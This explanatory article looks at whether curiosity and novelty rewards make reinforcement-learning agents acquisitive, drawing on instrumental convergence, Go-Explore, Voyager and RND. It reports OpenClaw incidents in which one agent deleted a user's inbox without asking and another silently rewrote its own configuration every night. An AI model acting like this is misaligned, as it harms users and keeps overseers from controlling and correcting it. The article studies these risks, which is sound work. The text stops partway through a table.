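# Do rewards for curiosity, novelty and skill-gathering train AI agents to acquire?

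## What does it mean to reward an agent for exploring or gaining skills?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (such as a game, a simulated building or a web browser), receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes to collect higher rewards. The reward usually reflects a task that somebody wants done, such as winning the game. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also rewarded agents for things that don't complete a task, such as reaching new places, getting better at predicting their surroundings, or adding to a stock of skills. They call these objectives curiosity, novelty, intrinsic motivation or skill discovery, depending on the details.

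An agent rewarded for exploring or gaining skills gathers something during training almost by definition. It is much less clear whether training leaves the agent with an acquisitive disposition, a lasting tendency to collect knowledge, skills, options or resources beyond what the current task needs. This matters to AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that accumulate more resources and capabilities than anyone intended.

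### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from one state to another and gives a reward. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Each run, called an episode, continues until it reaches an end point, and then the environment resets.

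Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on, then the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if the very next action earns it, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 a step after that. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours quick routes to a goal. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction lasts another step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1 the timing makes no difference, so a policy that dawdles scores as well as one that hurries. This looks like a technicality, but it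 decides whether a detour to pick something up costs anything.

Any agent has to find out which actions earn reward, so some exploration happens whatever the reward is. The simplest method is to take a random action now and then, and designers often reduce the share of random actions towards zero as training goes on. This exploration is part of the training procedure. Rewarding exploration goes further, because it changes what the agent is trained to achieve.

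### Task rewards and intrinsic rewards

A task-completion reward pays for a specified result: 1 for reaching the exit, say, and 0 for everything else. Someone has to turn the goal into a number, a job that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, assigns to the task designer. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, for example from how rarely it has visited the present state or how badly it predicted what just happened. Often researchers simply add the two, as in the formula that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) sets out:

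total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets the weight of the second term, which is called an exploration bonus when used this way. In Murphy's example, the bonus is large when the agent has seldom tried a given action in a given state. Without the task term, the intrinsic reward is the whole objective.

Designers use intrinsic rewards in practice because many problems have sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. If an agent must get forty actions right before it earns anything, random behaviour will almost never succeed, and until it does the training algorithm has nothing to work with. An intrinsic reward supplies feedback along the way, but its weight, β, is hard to set. Designers usually fix β by hand, yet *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its value can strongly affect learning, and that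 the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states.

An added reward can also change which behaviour is best. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, leave it and touch it again repeatedly instead of trying to win. The best policy stays the same if every state has a fixed score and the extra reward for a move is the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. Bonuses for novelty or surprise generally lack this form, since they depend on what the agent has already seen. So while such a bonus applies, the best policy for the combined reward may well be one that gathers more than the task requires.

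The other reason is open-ended learning, where nobody has defined a task. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, compare it to the early life of animals with complex behaviour, which play and learn for the sake of learning, without solving a task. The justification is that such learning prepares the agent for a wide range of later problems. Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018), in *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*, make a similar case for agents that live one uninterrupted life in a world too large to explore fully. They propose drives, separate from reward, that give the agent experience it can use to obtain reward later.

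In both accounts, curiosity is a means to the designer's ends, but the agent receives its intrinsic reward immediately, whether or not anyone ever uses the knowledge it gains. Open-ended methods still have an objective even when they have no task. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in these methods an engineered signal, such as prediction error, novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as development.

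Language-model agents that do research have renewed interest in the subject, but much of the vocabulary is used loosely. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) distinguishes finding answers to given questions from coming up with good questions, and argues that developers have concentrated on the former. It also objects that when an agent samples many answers, or searches through a tree of them, its model's weights stay fixed, so it varies its outputs without improving its predictions about the environment. The paper would reserve the word "curiosity" for a system that predicts how the environment responds to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for the improvement they should bring, and retains the improvement after the observations have left its context window (the text the model can take in at one time).

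An agent studying a new material meets this standard if it runs the experiment that would best separate its rival hypotheses and uses the result in its later work. Generating varied hypotheses and testing them in arbitrary order is not enough. An agent can try many things and discover a lot without anything in it that selects for learning, even if the standard is arguably too strict for an ordinary word.

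### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended for an observer if the series of artifacts it produces (designs, proofs, game strategies) is both novel and learnable. The observer watches the series and tries to predict the next artifacts. The series is novel if, no matter when the observer stops learning, less predictable artifacts are always still to come. It is learnable if studying more of the past artifacts makes later ones easier to predict.

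The novelty condition excludes a television that shows pure static, which is learnable but offers nothing new once the observer knows the statistics of the static. The learnability condition excludes a television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels, which stays novel but whose past channels don't help predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and a vastly more knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it.

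This definition covers a system's output but not what drives the system. One example from Hughes and colleagues is AlphaGo, a Go program whose successive strategies surprised expert players and taught them something. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning at Go, which is a plain task reward, so a task reward can produce open-ended output. A curiosity reward in a small closed world will not, because the agent runs out of things to learn.

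### Gathering as a means to other goals

An agent may also gather a great deal without being rewarded for gathering. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. The standard example is a chess robot, which has a reason to acquire more computing power and money because both would help it win more games, even though its goal mentions only chess. Exploration then follows as a by-product, since Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes systems searching new regions for resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because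 these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, meaning goals sought for the sake of something else, includes self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

Bostrom points out that if an agent wants knowledge only as a means to other goals, information is useful to it only as far as it improves its decisions. If learning takes time or effort, such an agent may prefer to know less. An agent rewarded for learning, however, has a reason to gather information even when it won't improve its decisions.

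Philosophers disagree about how far the thesis goes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in it but concludes that it may have little predictive use, because one often cannot rank an agent's choices by the power they bring without knowing its final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires do bias a rational agent towards certain choices, including ones that leave less to chance. The modest version needed here is that some things are useful for many goals. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how that works.

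### The key world

The key world is a hall with ten side rooms: an exit, a screen room and eight locked rooms. The agent starts each episode in the hall, which contains a key.

| Where the agent is | What one action can do |
|---|---|
| Hall, without the key | Stay, enter the exit, enter the screen room, or pick up the key |
| Hall, with the key | Stay, enter the exit, enter the screen room, or enter any one of the eight locked rooms |
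| Screen room or a locked room | Stay, or return to the hall |
| Exit | Nothing: the episode is over |

The screen room has a screen that shows one of eight images at each step, chosen uniformly at random regardless of what the agent does. Once the agent picks up the key, it keeps it until the episode ends and the reset puts the key back in the hall.

An agent in this world can acquire knowledge, skills, options or resources. Knowledge is the ability to predict. For example, the agent may learn that the key opens the locked rooms, or that the eight images are equally likely. A skill is the ability to bring about a result reliably, such as fetching the key and entering the fifth locked room on request. Options are the outcomes the agent can still reach. From the hall, it can reach any of four situations in one action without the key, and any of eleven with it. A resource is something the agent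 holds that lets it do more, which here is the key.

Knowledge, skills and resources need not come together. An agent could know all about the locked rooms and never touch the key, or carry the key without knowing what it is for. Research on intrinsic motivation mostly concerns knowledge and skills. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, divides the field into knowledge acquisition and skill learning. Schaul and colleagues add drives that concern options, such as a preference for states from which many others are within easy reach. None of the drives they list rewards holding resources. An agent with one of these drives would pick up resources because they lead to something else it is rewarded for, or because having them is a new experience.

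Now suppose the agent has a plain task, with a reward of 1 for entering the exit, nothing for anything else, and γ = 0.9. If it goes straight to the exit, it earns the reward with its first action and the return is 1. If it picks up the key first, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A detour through the screen room takes two extra steps and lowers the return to 0.81. The best policy is therefore to leave the key where it is, but only because of the discount. With γ = 1, the agent could take the key and still score 1, so the reward would give it no reason to take the key or leave it.

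Suppose instead that the goal is equally likely to be in any of the ten side rooms. Eight of the ten goals then need the key. If the agent learns the goal at the start, the best policy takes the key for those eight and leaves it behind when the goal is the exit or the screen room. If the agent learns the goal only after its first action, picking up the key first puts every room one step away and guarantees a return of 0.9. Waiting in the hall gives 0.9 for two of the goals and 0.81 for the other eight, an average of 0.828, and the other first moves do worse still. Taking the key is now the best first move even though the agent gets no reward for having it, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner's theorems on power-seeking make this averaging over goals precise for a wide class of environments.

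### What the objective favours and what the policy seeks

All of these figures describe objectives. They show which behaviour would score best, and one can calculate them without training anything. A trained policy, by contrast, is whatever network the training produced, and its behaviour can differ from the best-scoring behaviour, especially in situations that the training did not cover.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case similar to the key world. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The objective had rewarded opening chests, but the policy had learned to seek keys. Thorstad doubts that this carries over to more capable systems, since many such examples rely on very simple agents. Thorstad also argues that a thing can be useful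 for many goals without agents being likely to pursue it, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

The key world allows a direct version of the test. We can train a policy only on goals in the locked rooms, where fetching the key is always right, and then give it the task of going to the exit. The exit task favours leaving the key, by 1 to 0.9, so a policy that picks it up anyway has a habit that the current objective does not favour. The same test applies to a policy trained on a novelty bonus, once the bonus is removed. One complication is that in systems such as Voyager and Go-Explore, a program around the policy does much of the exploring. For every kind of reward, then, we should distinguish what the objective favours from what the trained policy comes to seek.

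## Is the drive to explore in the agent or in the program around it?

Many systems that explore combine a policy, which picks each action, with an outer loop, a program around the policy that selects goals, keeps an archive of what the system has found, or chooses which agents survive. Behaviour alone doesn't show which part is responsible for the exploring. This matters for safety because a drive in the outer loop stops when an operator stops or edits the loop, while a drive that training has put in the policy remains when a company uses the same policy for something else.

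Novelty search, Go-Explore and Voyager are well-known exploration systems. Three questions help locate the drive to explore in each: what does training change, what does it reward, and what would the policy do on its own?

### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The score usually measures progress towards a goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) instead scored candidates by how much their behaviour differed from that of earlier candidates.

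In their maze experiment, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot, using sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal. The network gets one run, and the algorithm notes where the robot ends up. A robot that ends at x gets a novelty score equal to its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

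The neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, are the end positions of robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they were tested. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero. Any robot that scores above a threshold joins the archive, and the networks controlling the highest-scoring robots reproduce. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that some versions archive randomly chosen individuals instead.

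The harder of the two mazes has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so a score based on distance to the goal draws the population into them. Evolution with that score solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, selecting parents at random solved it in 4, and novelty search solved it in 39. Novelty search's success depended on the maze being enclosed, though. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the empty space outside, robots could score well on novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs.

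The pressure towards novelty acts between generations, when the algorithm picks parents, and the resulting robots do not seek novelty themselves. A network's weights stay fixed during its run, and none of its sensors reports what is in the archive, so the robot cannot tell a new place from an old one. Lehman and Stanley observed that successful robots typically drove straight through the maze. On a second run, such a robot should head for the same spot, even though that spot is no longer novel.

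Selection can still give the robots a habit of acquiring something, as the key world shows. Suppose each candidate is a fixed policy, its behaviour is the room it ends in, and the distance between two behaviours is 0 for the same room and 1 for different rooms. Let k be 3, and suppose five earlier policies ended in the exit and five in the screen room. Another policy that goes to the exit scores 0, while one that takes the key and enters the fifth locked room scores 1, so selection favours taking the key. If the population later spreads evenly over the eleven possible end points (the hall and the ten side rooms), eight in every eleven policies take the key. But each policy always ends in one particular room, so selection for novelty has produced the habit of taking the key without making any policy seek novelty itself.

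Novelty search may also shape how a lineage changes. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* claims that such a search inevitably produces evolvability, the capacity to produce offspring that behave in varied ways. But evolvability concerns a robot's descendants, so a robot that drives the same route all its life can still have it.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore tackles games in which random play almost never scores. As first described in *Go-Explore* (2019), the program keeps an archive of situations and the routes to them, and repeats one cycle: choose a situation from the archive, return to it, explore from there, and add whatever is new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, give the details. The program groups similar-looking screens into cells, and it picks a cell to return to with a probability proportional to a weight:

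W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of earlier bursts of exploration that visited the cell. Returning takes no skill, since the program simply reloads a saved state of the game. Exploring means 100 random actions. At this stage there is no trained policy at all, so the whole preference for rarely visited places sits in that one formula.

The formula can also include a preference for resources. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where keys open doors, one version of Ecoffet and colleagues' system added 1 to the weight of whichever cell held the most keys at a given location. Suppose the program has visited a location 99 times without a key and 3 times with one. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.5, so it returns to the key-holding state five times as often. Adding the key bonus, and ignoring the formula's other terms, raises this to fifteen times as often. The bonus creates a strong preference for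 holding keys, which a programmer can easily remove by deleting that term.

Only the next phase uses a neural network, which it trains on the best routes found, with the game's own score as the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge the networks averaged 43,791 points against a previous best of 11,618, and with the game-specific additions they averaged 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. But the networks learn to play well from demonstrations that include the successful routes and leave out the fruitless wandering.

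A later version does train a policy during exploration. The program chooses a cell, and the policy has to reach it by following a known route through other cells. The policy earns 1 for each cell it reaches along the way, 3 for the last one, and the game's reward, limited to between −2 and 2. After it arrives, half of the time it explores by heading for further cells that the program sets, about a tenth of which are neighbouring cells not yet in the archive. This found over four times as many new cells as random actions did. The two methods did equally well at the start of training, which suggests that the gain came from the policy getting better at reaching cells. The program still chose which cells to aim for.

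Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore with an agent whose reward included the preference for novelty. The task was to make a simulated robot arm put an object on a shelf. They used the same cells as Go-Explore and gave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a bonus of 1/√n for entering a cell, where n was the number of episodes that had reached it. Go-Explore used nearly the same formula as a selection rule rather than a reward. The rewarded agent did far worse, finding only a fraction of the cells after a billion frames, fifty times as many as Go-Explore used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. A system can therefore explore very well without any part of it having learned to explore, and training a policy to seek novelty may produce a poor explorer.

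### Voyager

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built it around GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that they could query but not alter. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. A prompt lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures, and asks GPT-4 for the next task.
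2. GPT-4 writes a short program to carry out the task, with up to five relevant programs from a library to build on.
3. The program runs in the game. Error messages and game feedback go back to GPT-4, and another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. The system allows four attempts before it moves on.
4. If the program worked, the system stores it in the library as a new skill.

The prompt in the first step states that the aim is to "discover as many diverse things as possible". It also tells GPT-4 to propose novel tasks, look for rare resources and keep upgrading equipment. It forbids building a shelter and gives the reason that the player doesn't want to stay in one place.

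Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the systems Wang and colleagues compared it with, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, the best of the others, its first stone tool 8.5 times faster and its first iron tool 6.4 times faster. Only Voyager made diamond tools, and it did so in only one of three runs. With so few runs, the exact ratios are less reliable than the overall finding that Voyager did much better.

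Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Replacing the curriculum (the step that proposes tasks) with a random one cut the number of items the system found by 93%, and removing the check on whether a task had succeeded cut it by 73%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. When GPT-3.5, a weaker model, wrote the programs, the system found less than a fifth as many items.

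Voyager did not change GPT-4's weights, so it never rewarded the model for novelty. AutoGPT also ran on GPT-4 and had the same open-ended aim, but it lagged far behind without Voyager's curriculum, library and checks. The acquired skills are also stored outside the model. When Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, AutoGPT completed some tasks in a new world that it had failed every time without it.

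GPT-4 does contribute a lot. It knows from its original training how Minecraft works and can guess which tasks would be new and feasible, which is probably why the random curriculum did so badly. This knowledge gives it an ability to explore, which the prompt directs. If the prompt asked for one log, a model that follows instructions well would presumably use the same knowledge to gather one and stop. Collecting rare resources is also the assigned task in Voyager, so even persistent collecting isn't evidence of an acquisitive disposition.

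Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. They emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it a single task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. They recorded whether it succeeded and how quickly. If they had also counted the items it picked up that the task didn't require, they would have shown whether the agent still tended to collect things without the exploration prompt.

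| System | What the outer loop does | What training changes | What that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Scores robots for novelty and picks parents | The robots' networks, from one generation to the next | Ending somewhere new |
| Go-Explore, original | Returns to rarely visited cells and acts at random | A network trained afterwards | Game or task score |
| Go-Explore with a policy | Picks the cells to head for | A policy that travels to given cells | Reaching those cells, plus game score |
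| Agent with a count bonus | Counts visits | The policy | Entering rarely visited cells, plus task success |
| Voyager | Prompts for new tasks and stores working programs | Nothing | Nothing |

### How the drive could move into the policy

A drive to explore that starts in the outer loop can move into the agent, for example if developers train a policy on the loop's records. Go-Explore already does this, but its policy learns from the results of the search rather than from the search process. Voyager's full logs would pass on more of that process, since they show a model reading its inventory, identifying what it has never made and proposing to make it. A model trained on those logs with the exploration prompt included would probably learn to explore when told to. If the developer removed the prompt from the logs, the model might learn to explore in any similar situation, which is much closer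 to having a drive of its own.

Developers could also reward the policy with the loop's score, for example by training a language model on a reward for every new item. What the policy learns then depends on what it can observe. Suppose a novelty bonus in the key world is given only for entering rooms that no earlier episode reached. A policy that can't see which rooms those are can't aim for a new one. Training has to keep changing its weights to send it to each new room, and if training stops, the policy keeps visiting some particular room. If the policy can see a list of visited rooms, it can learn a general rule of going to unvisited ones, which would still work in a different building. Experiments that remove the bonus can test whether bonuses leave such a goal behind in practice.

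Finally, the drive can get into a policy when training favours agents that do their own exploring, even without a novelty reward. For example, in each episode a reward of 1 might lie in one of the eight locked rooms, chosen at random, without the agent being told which. With γ = 0.9, a policy that fetches the key and always enters the same room earns 0.11 on average, while one that fetches the key and searches the rooms in turn earns about 0.48. A plain task reward therefore favours a policy that searches when the world changes from episode to episode. The robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze had no such need to search, because the maze stayed the same and a fixed route was enough.

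### Three levels of incentive

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three terms that apply to these cases. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes to get, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents in effect pursue, and the paper ascribes these to agents that can themselves learn. In novelty search, the ideal objective might be a robot that can cross the maze, and the explicit incentive is to end somewhere new. The robots don't learn during their runs, so they hardly have agent incentives.

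The paper's main example is biological evolution, treated as if its ideal objective had been to create beneficial general intelligence, but its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served survival and reproduction in their ancestors' environment. These desires no longer reliably serve those ends, as obesity and birth control show. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman don't see this as simply a failure, because they think much of what is valuable in human life comes from people pursuing things other than reproduction.

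The analogy shows that a search process can produce agents with aims of their own that nobody could infer from the explicit incentive. It is a much weaker reason to expect acquisitive AI from novelty rewards. Animals need food and territory to survive, so evolution selected for acquisition more or less directly. A robot in novelty search needs only an unusual end position to stay in the population. If it picks up a key, it does so because the key leads somewhere new. Animals also learn during their lives and face changing surroundings, which favors the evolution of general drives over fixed routes. The analogy fits the hidden-reward version of the key world quite well, but it fits Lehman and Stanley's maze badly and barely applies to Voyager, where no selection acts on the weights.

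Evolution is also a single case, and the paper reports mixed evidence on whether a rerun would turn out similarly. It adds that foxes can be bred for tameness within 30 generations, so later selection can reshape what agents pursue. But it also notes that efforts to steer whole ecosystems have often gone wrong, as when Australia released cane toads that did great damage and left the original problem untouched. On this view, designing open-ended search is more like regulating an economy than designing a product, so the paper offers few confident recommendations.

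### Are language-model agents curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that language-model agents sample but aren't curious, and they name Voyager as an example. They accept that Voyager's library changes what the agent does next, but they consider it a memory that people mistake for learning. They object that nothing in Voyager predicts how the game will respond and scores those predictions, so the system can't choose actions in order to improve them.

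The best reply is that a model can learn while its weights stay fixed. A language model's predictions about its environment can improve as it reads more observations, and some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian inference (updating beliefs in proportion to the evidence). Amayuelas and colleagues grant that such a model may be predicting its environment and updating on what it sees. But they maintain that it doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them or retain what it learns afterwards, both of which their standard also requires. They doubt that better prompting could supply either.

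The point about choosing actions holds for many current agents, but it doesn't follow from fixed weights. The policy that searches the locked rooms also has fixed weights, and it opens each door to find out what is inside. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning because the policy learns a way of learning, which it then uses at run time. The paper acknowledges this complication and cites an attempt to train a policy to maximise the learning progress of a frozen model, which worked only when the agent's actions left the environment unchanged. So a policy with fixed weights can choose actions in order to learn, but this is hard to achieve. The requirement that lessons persist seems to be more about the word "curiosity" than about the drive, since an agent can spend a week investigating something even if it then forgets everything it learned.

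One of the paper's examples, WorldLLM, shows that curiosity can also come from outside the model. WorldLLM keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves, revises them when observations contradict them, and chooses actions according to how badly the hypotheses predict the outcome. By the paper's standard, it counts as curious within a given domain, even though the language model's weights never change.

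This dispute matters less to the question of acquisition, however, than it might seem. Voyager isn't curious in the strict sense and still gathered 63 kinds of item. The paper's test for choosing actions in order to learn also measures something other than a lasting drive. An agent passes if it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions and loses that preference when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic signal. Losing it would show that the signal caused the preference, whereas a disposition that training had left in the policy would persist without the signal.

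### Which risks need a drive in the policy?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety research has to come before open-ended agents are deployed. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, whose novelty condition implies that the system will always eventually produce something harder to foresee. A safety check made today covers the outputs that the observer can anticipate, so it can't show that the later ones are safe.

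The argument is sound about unpredictability, but it needs another premise to establish harm. An endless series of new chess openings would fit the definition and hurt nobody. The case for danger has to rest on what the system can do in the world, and for this Sheth and colleagues cite incidents with OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that works with people's real accounts. In one, the agent was handling a user's email when the software condensed its working memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A task and a badly managed memory were enough to cause this without any drive.

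Most of the risks on their list can likewise arise whether or not the policy has any taste for novelty. Instructions can go out of date as a system gains skills, and nobody may be able to reconstruct how it arrived at a result. A system can also waste resources. FunSearch, a program that combines a language model with evolutionary search, took about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. It used a lot of computing power because its loop kept running, which didn't require the model to have any drive to acquire computing power. The growing collections of downloadable skills for agents also bring security holes without any such drive. Some of the social risks do depend on training, such as models learning to mislead the people who rate them, but that results from rewarding approval, not exploration.

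The exception is their warning, when discussing misalignment, that open-ended systems may develop "intrinsic drives" that diverge from the incentives their designers set up. Such drives would have to be in the agents themselves. They support the warning with the evolutionary analogy again, this time using a taste for sugar, and it has the same weaknesses here.

Another OpenClaw incident falls in between. An agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. The change lasted from session to session, as a drive would, and no human had written the instructions, but they were stored in a text file. A system can therefore acquire something like a lasting disposition without training, and an operator who notices it can remove it by restoring the old file.

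Where the drive to explore lies affects which remedies work. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how much more complex each new output may be than the last, having people decide which outputs the system may build on, and repeating safety tests while it runs. Nearly all of these remedies act on the outer loop, which is the right place to act for the incidents Sheth and colleagues describe. The remedies would do much less about a policy that had learned to explore for itself, because it could keep exploring when used in a different program.

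## What does an agent rewarded for novelty gather?

Designers can reward the policy itself for reaching unfamiliar states, instead of leaving exploration to an outer loop. The policy then learns how to reach those states through training. If novelty rewards ever produce a disposition to acquire, it should form in these agents, so it helps to know what they gather while the reward is on.

### Counting visits

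The simplest novelty reward is a count bonus of 1/√n, like the one Ecoffet and colleagues gave their robot-arm agent. If n is the number of visits to a state, including the current one, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Suppose that in the key world only entries into side rooms count, and the agent has entered the screen room 99 times without ever taking the key. The next visit to the screen room pays 0.1, and going back and forth for ever is worth about 0.5 with γ = 0.9. Taking the key pays nothing in itself, but it opens eight first visits worth 1 each. The first comes one step later and the rest follow every two steps, so together they are worth

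0.9 + 0.9³ + … + 0.9¹⁵ = 3.86

The bonus therefore strongly favours taking the key, although nothing in the formula refers to keys.

This doesn't last. Once the agent has entered the screen room and all the locked rooms 99 times each, fetching the key and touring the rooms is worth 0.47, while going back and forth to the screen room is worth 0.52 because its bonuses start one step sooner. Picking up the key is then no longer worth the one action it takes. A count bonus makes a resource valuable only while it leads somewhere new, so the agent has no reason to keep it afterwards.

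### Bonuses from prediction error

Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Prediction error can stand in for the count. In the version that Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017, a second network learns to predict what each action will lead to, and the agent earns a bonus for that network's mistakes:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

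Here xₜ is the image at step t, aₜ is the action, φ condenses an image into a short list of numbers, and f predicts that list for the next image. The predictions improve with experience, so the bonus shrinks in familiar places. The bonus persists where outcomes are random, so the agent can get stuck watching noise (the noisy-TV problem).

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone, with no reward for points, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In about three quarters of the Atari games, the agent scored more points than random play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a half-broken wall forms patterns that are harder to predict, so the agent kept hitting bricks and so scored points. It also tried not to run out of lives, because that restores the full wall, which it had already seen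 many times. In games where scoring had little to do with reaching unfamiliar situations, the agent sometimes did worse than random play.

Random network distillation (RND) uses an easier prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set up two networks that both take the current image as input. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network trains to copy the target's output on the images the agent has seen, and the agent's bonus is the remaining error:

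bonus = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The predictor copies the target's arbitrary output well only for images similar to those it has trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the mixture grew.

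### Keys and rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and an agent must collect keys and open doors to see them all. Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the RND bonus alone, for about two billion frames. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They picked up keys on the way, because keys lead to new rooms, and this raised their game scores. But the scores did not stay high. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to keep interacting with an object once the interaction became repetitive. The count bonus works the same way in the key world.

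They then added the game's own reward. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The bonus also raised scores from 0 to 1,859 in Venture and from 105 to 8,666 in Private Eye. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward.

These scores were a landmark in 2018, but later agents beat them. Go-Explore's networks averaged more than five times as many points in Montezuma's Revenge. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) stayed closer to RND in *Self-supervised network distillation*, but they also trained the target network so that it would separate images that look alike. Their agents completed the first level, which one long RND run had done once. The best score in each run averaged 14,973 for their strongest version and 6,689 for an RND agent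 they retrained for comparison.

Once the original agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed close to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that the bonus was still high in these states because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seldom been in them. This comes from watching the agent play, and they give no figures for how often it happened. If their explanation is right, the bonus drew the agent to whatever was rare, whether or not it was useful.

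The agent also rarely saved keys for later. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two nearer doors shut and carry two keys to the end. Instead, it used its keys on the doors it came to first, even though saving them would have led to a new room and eventually a new level. Novelty reward didn't train the agent to hoard in this case, although hoarding would have served its own objective.

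The agent also earned points for opening the near doors, so the result doesn't show what it would have done for novelty alone. It might well have done the same, because it discounted later novelty. Burda and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the bonus. At that rate, saving a key for a far room with five times as much novelty as a near one makes sense only if the far room is less than about 160 steps further away. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play.

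### Resource gathering in Crafter

Crafter gives more direct evidence, because most of the game is gathering. It is a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which a player needs wood to make a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine stone. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) trained two agents in Crafter for a million steps without any task reward. One used RND, and the other, Plan2Explore, sought out states from which it expected to learn the most. For comparison, Hafner trained a third agent, DreamerV2, on Crafter's own reward, which mainly gives 1 point for each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, the first time the agent completes it in an episode. For some of these achievements, the table shows the percentage of training episodes in which each agent completed them at least once.

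| | Random play | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 (task reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
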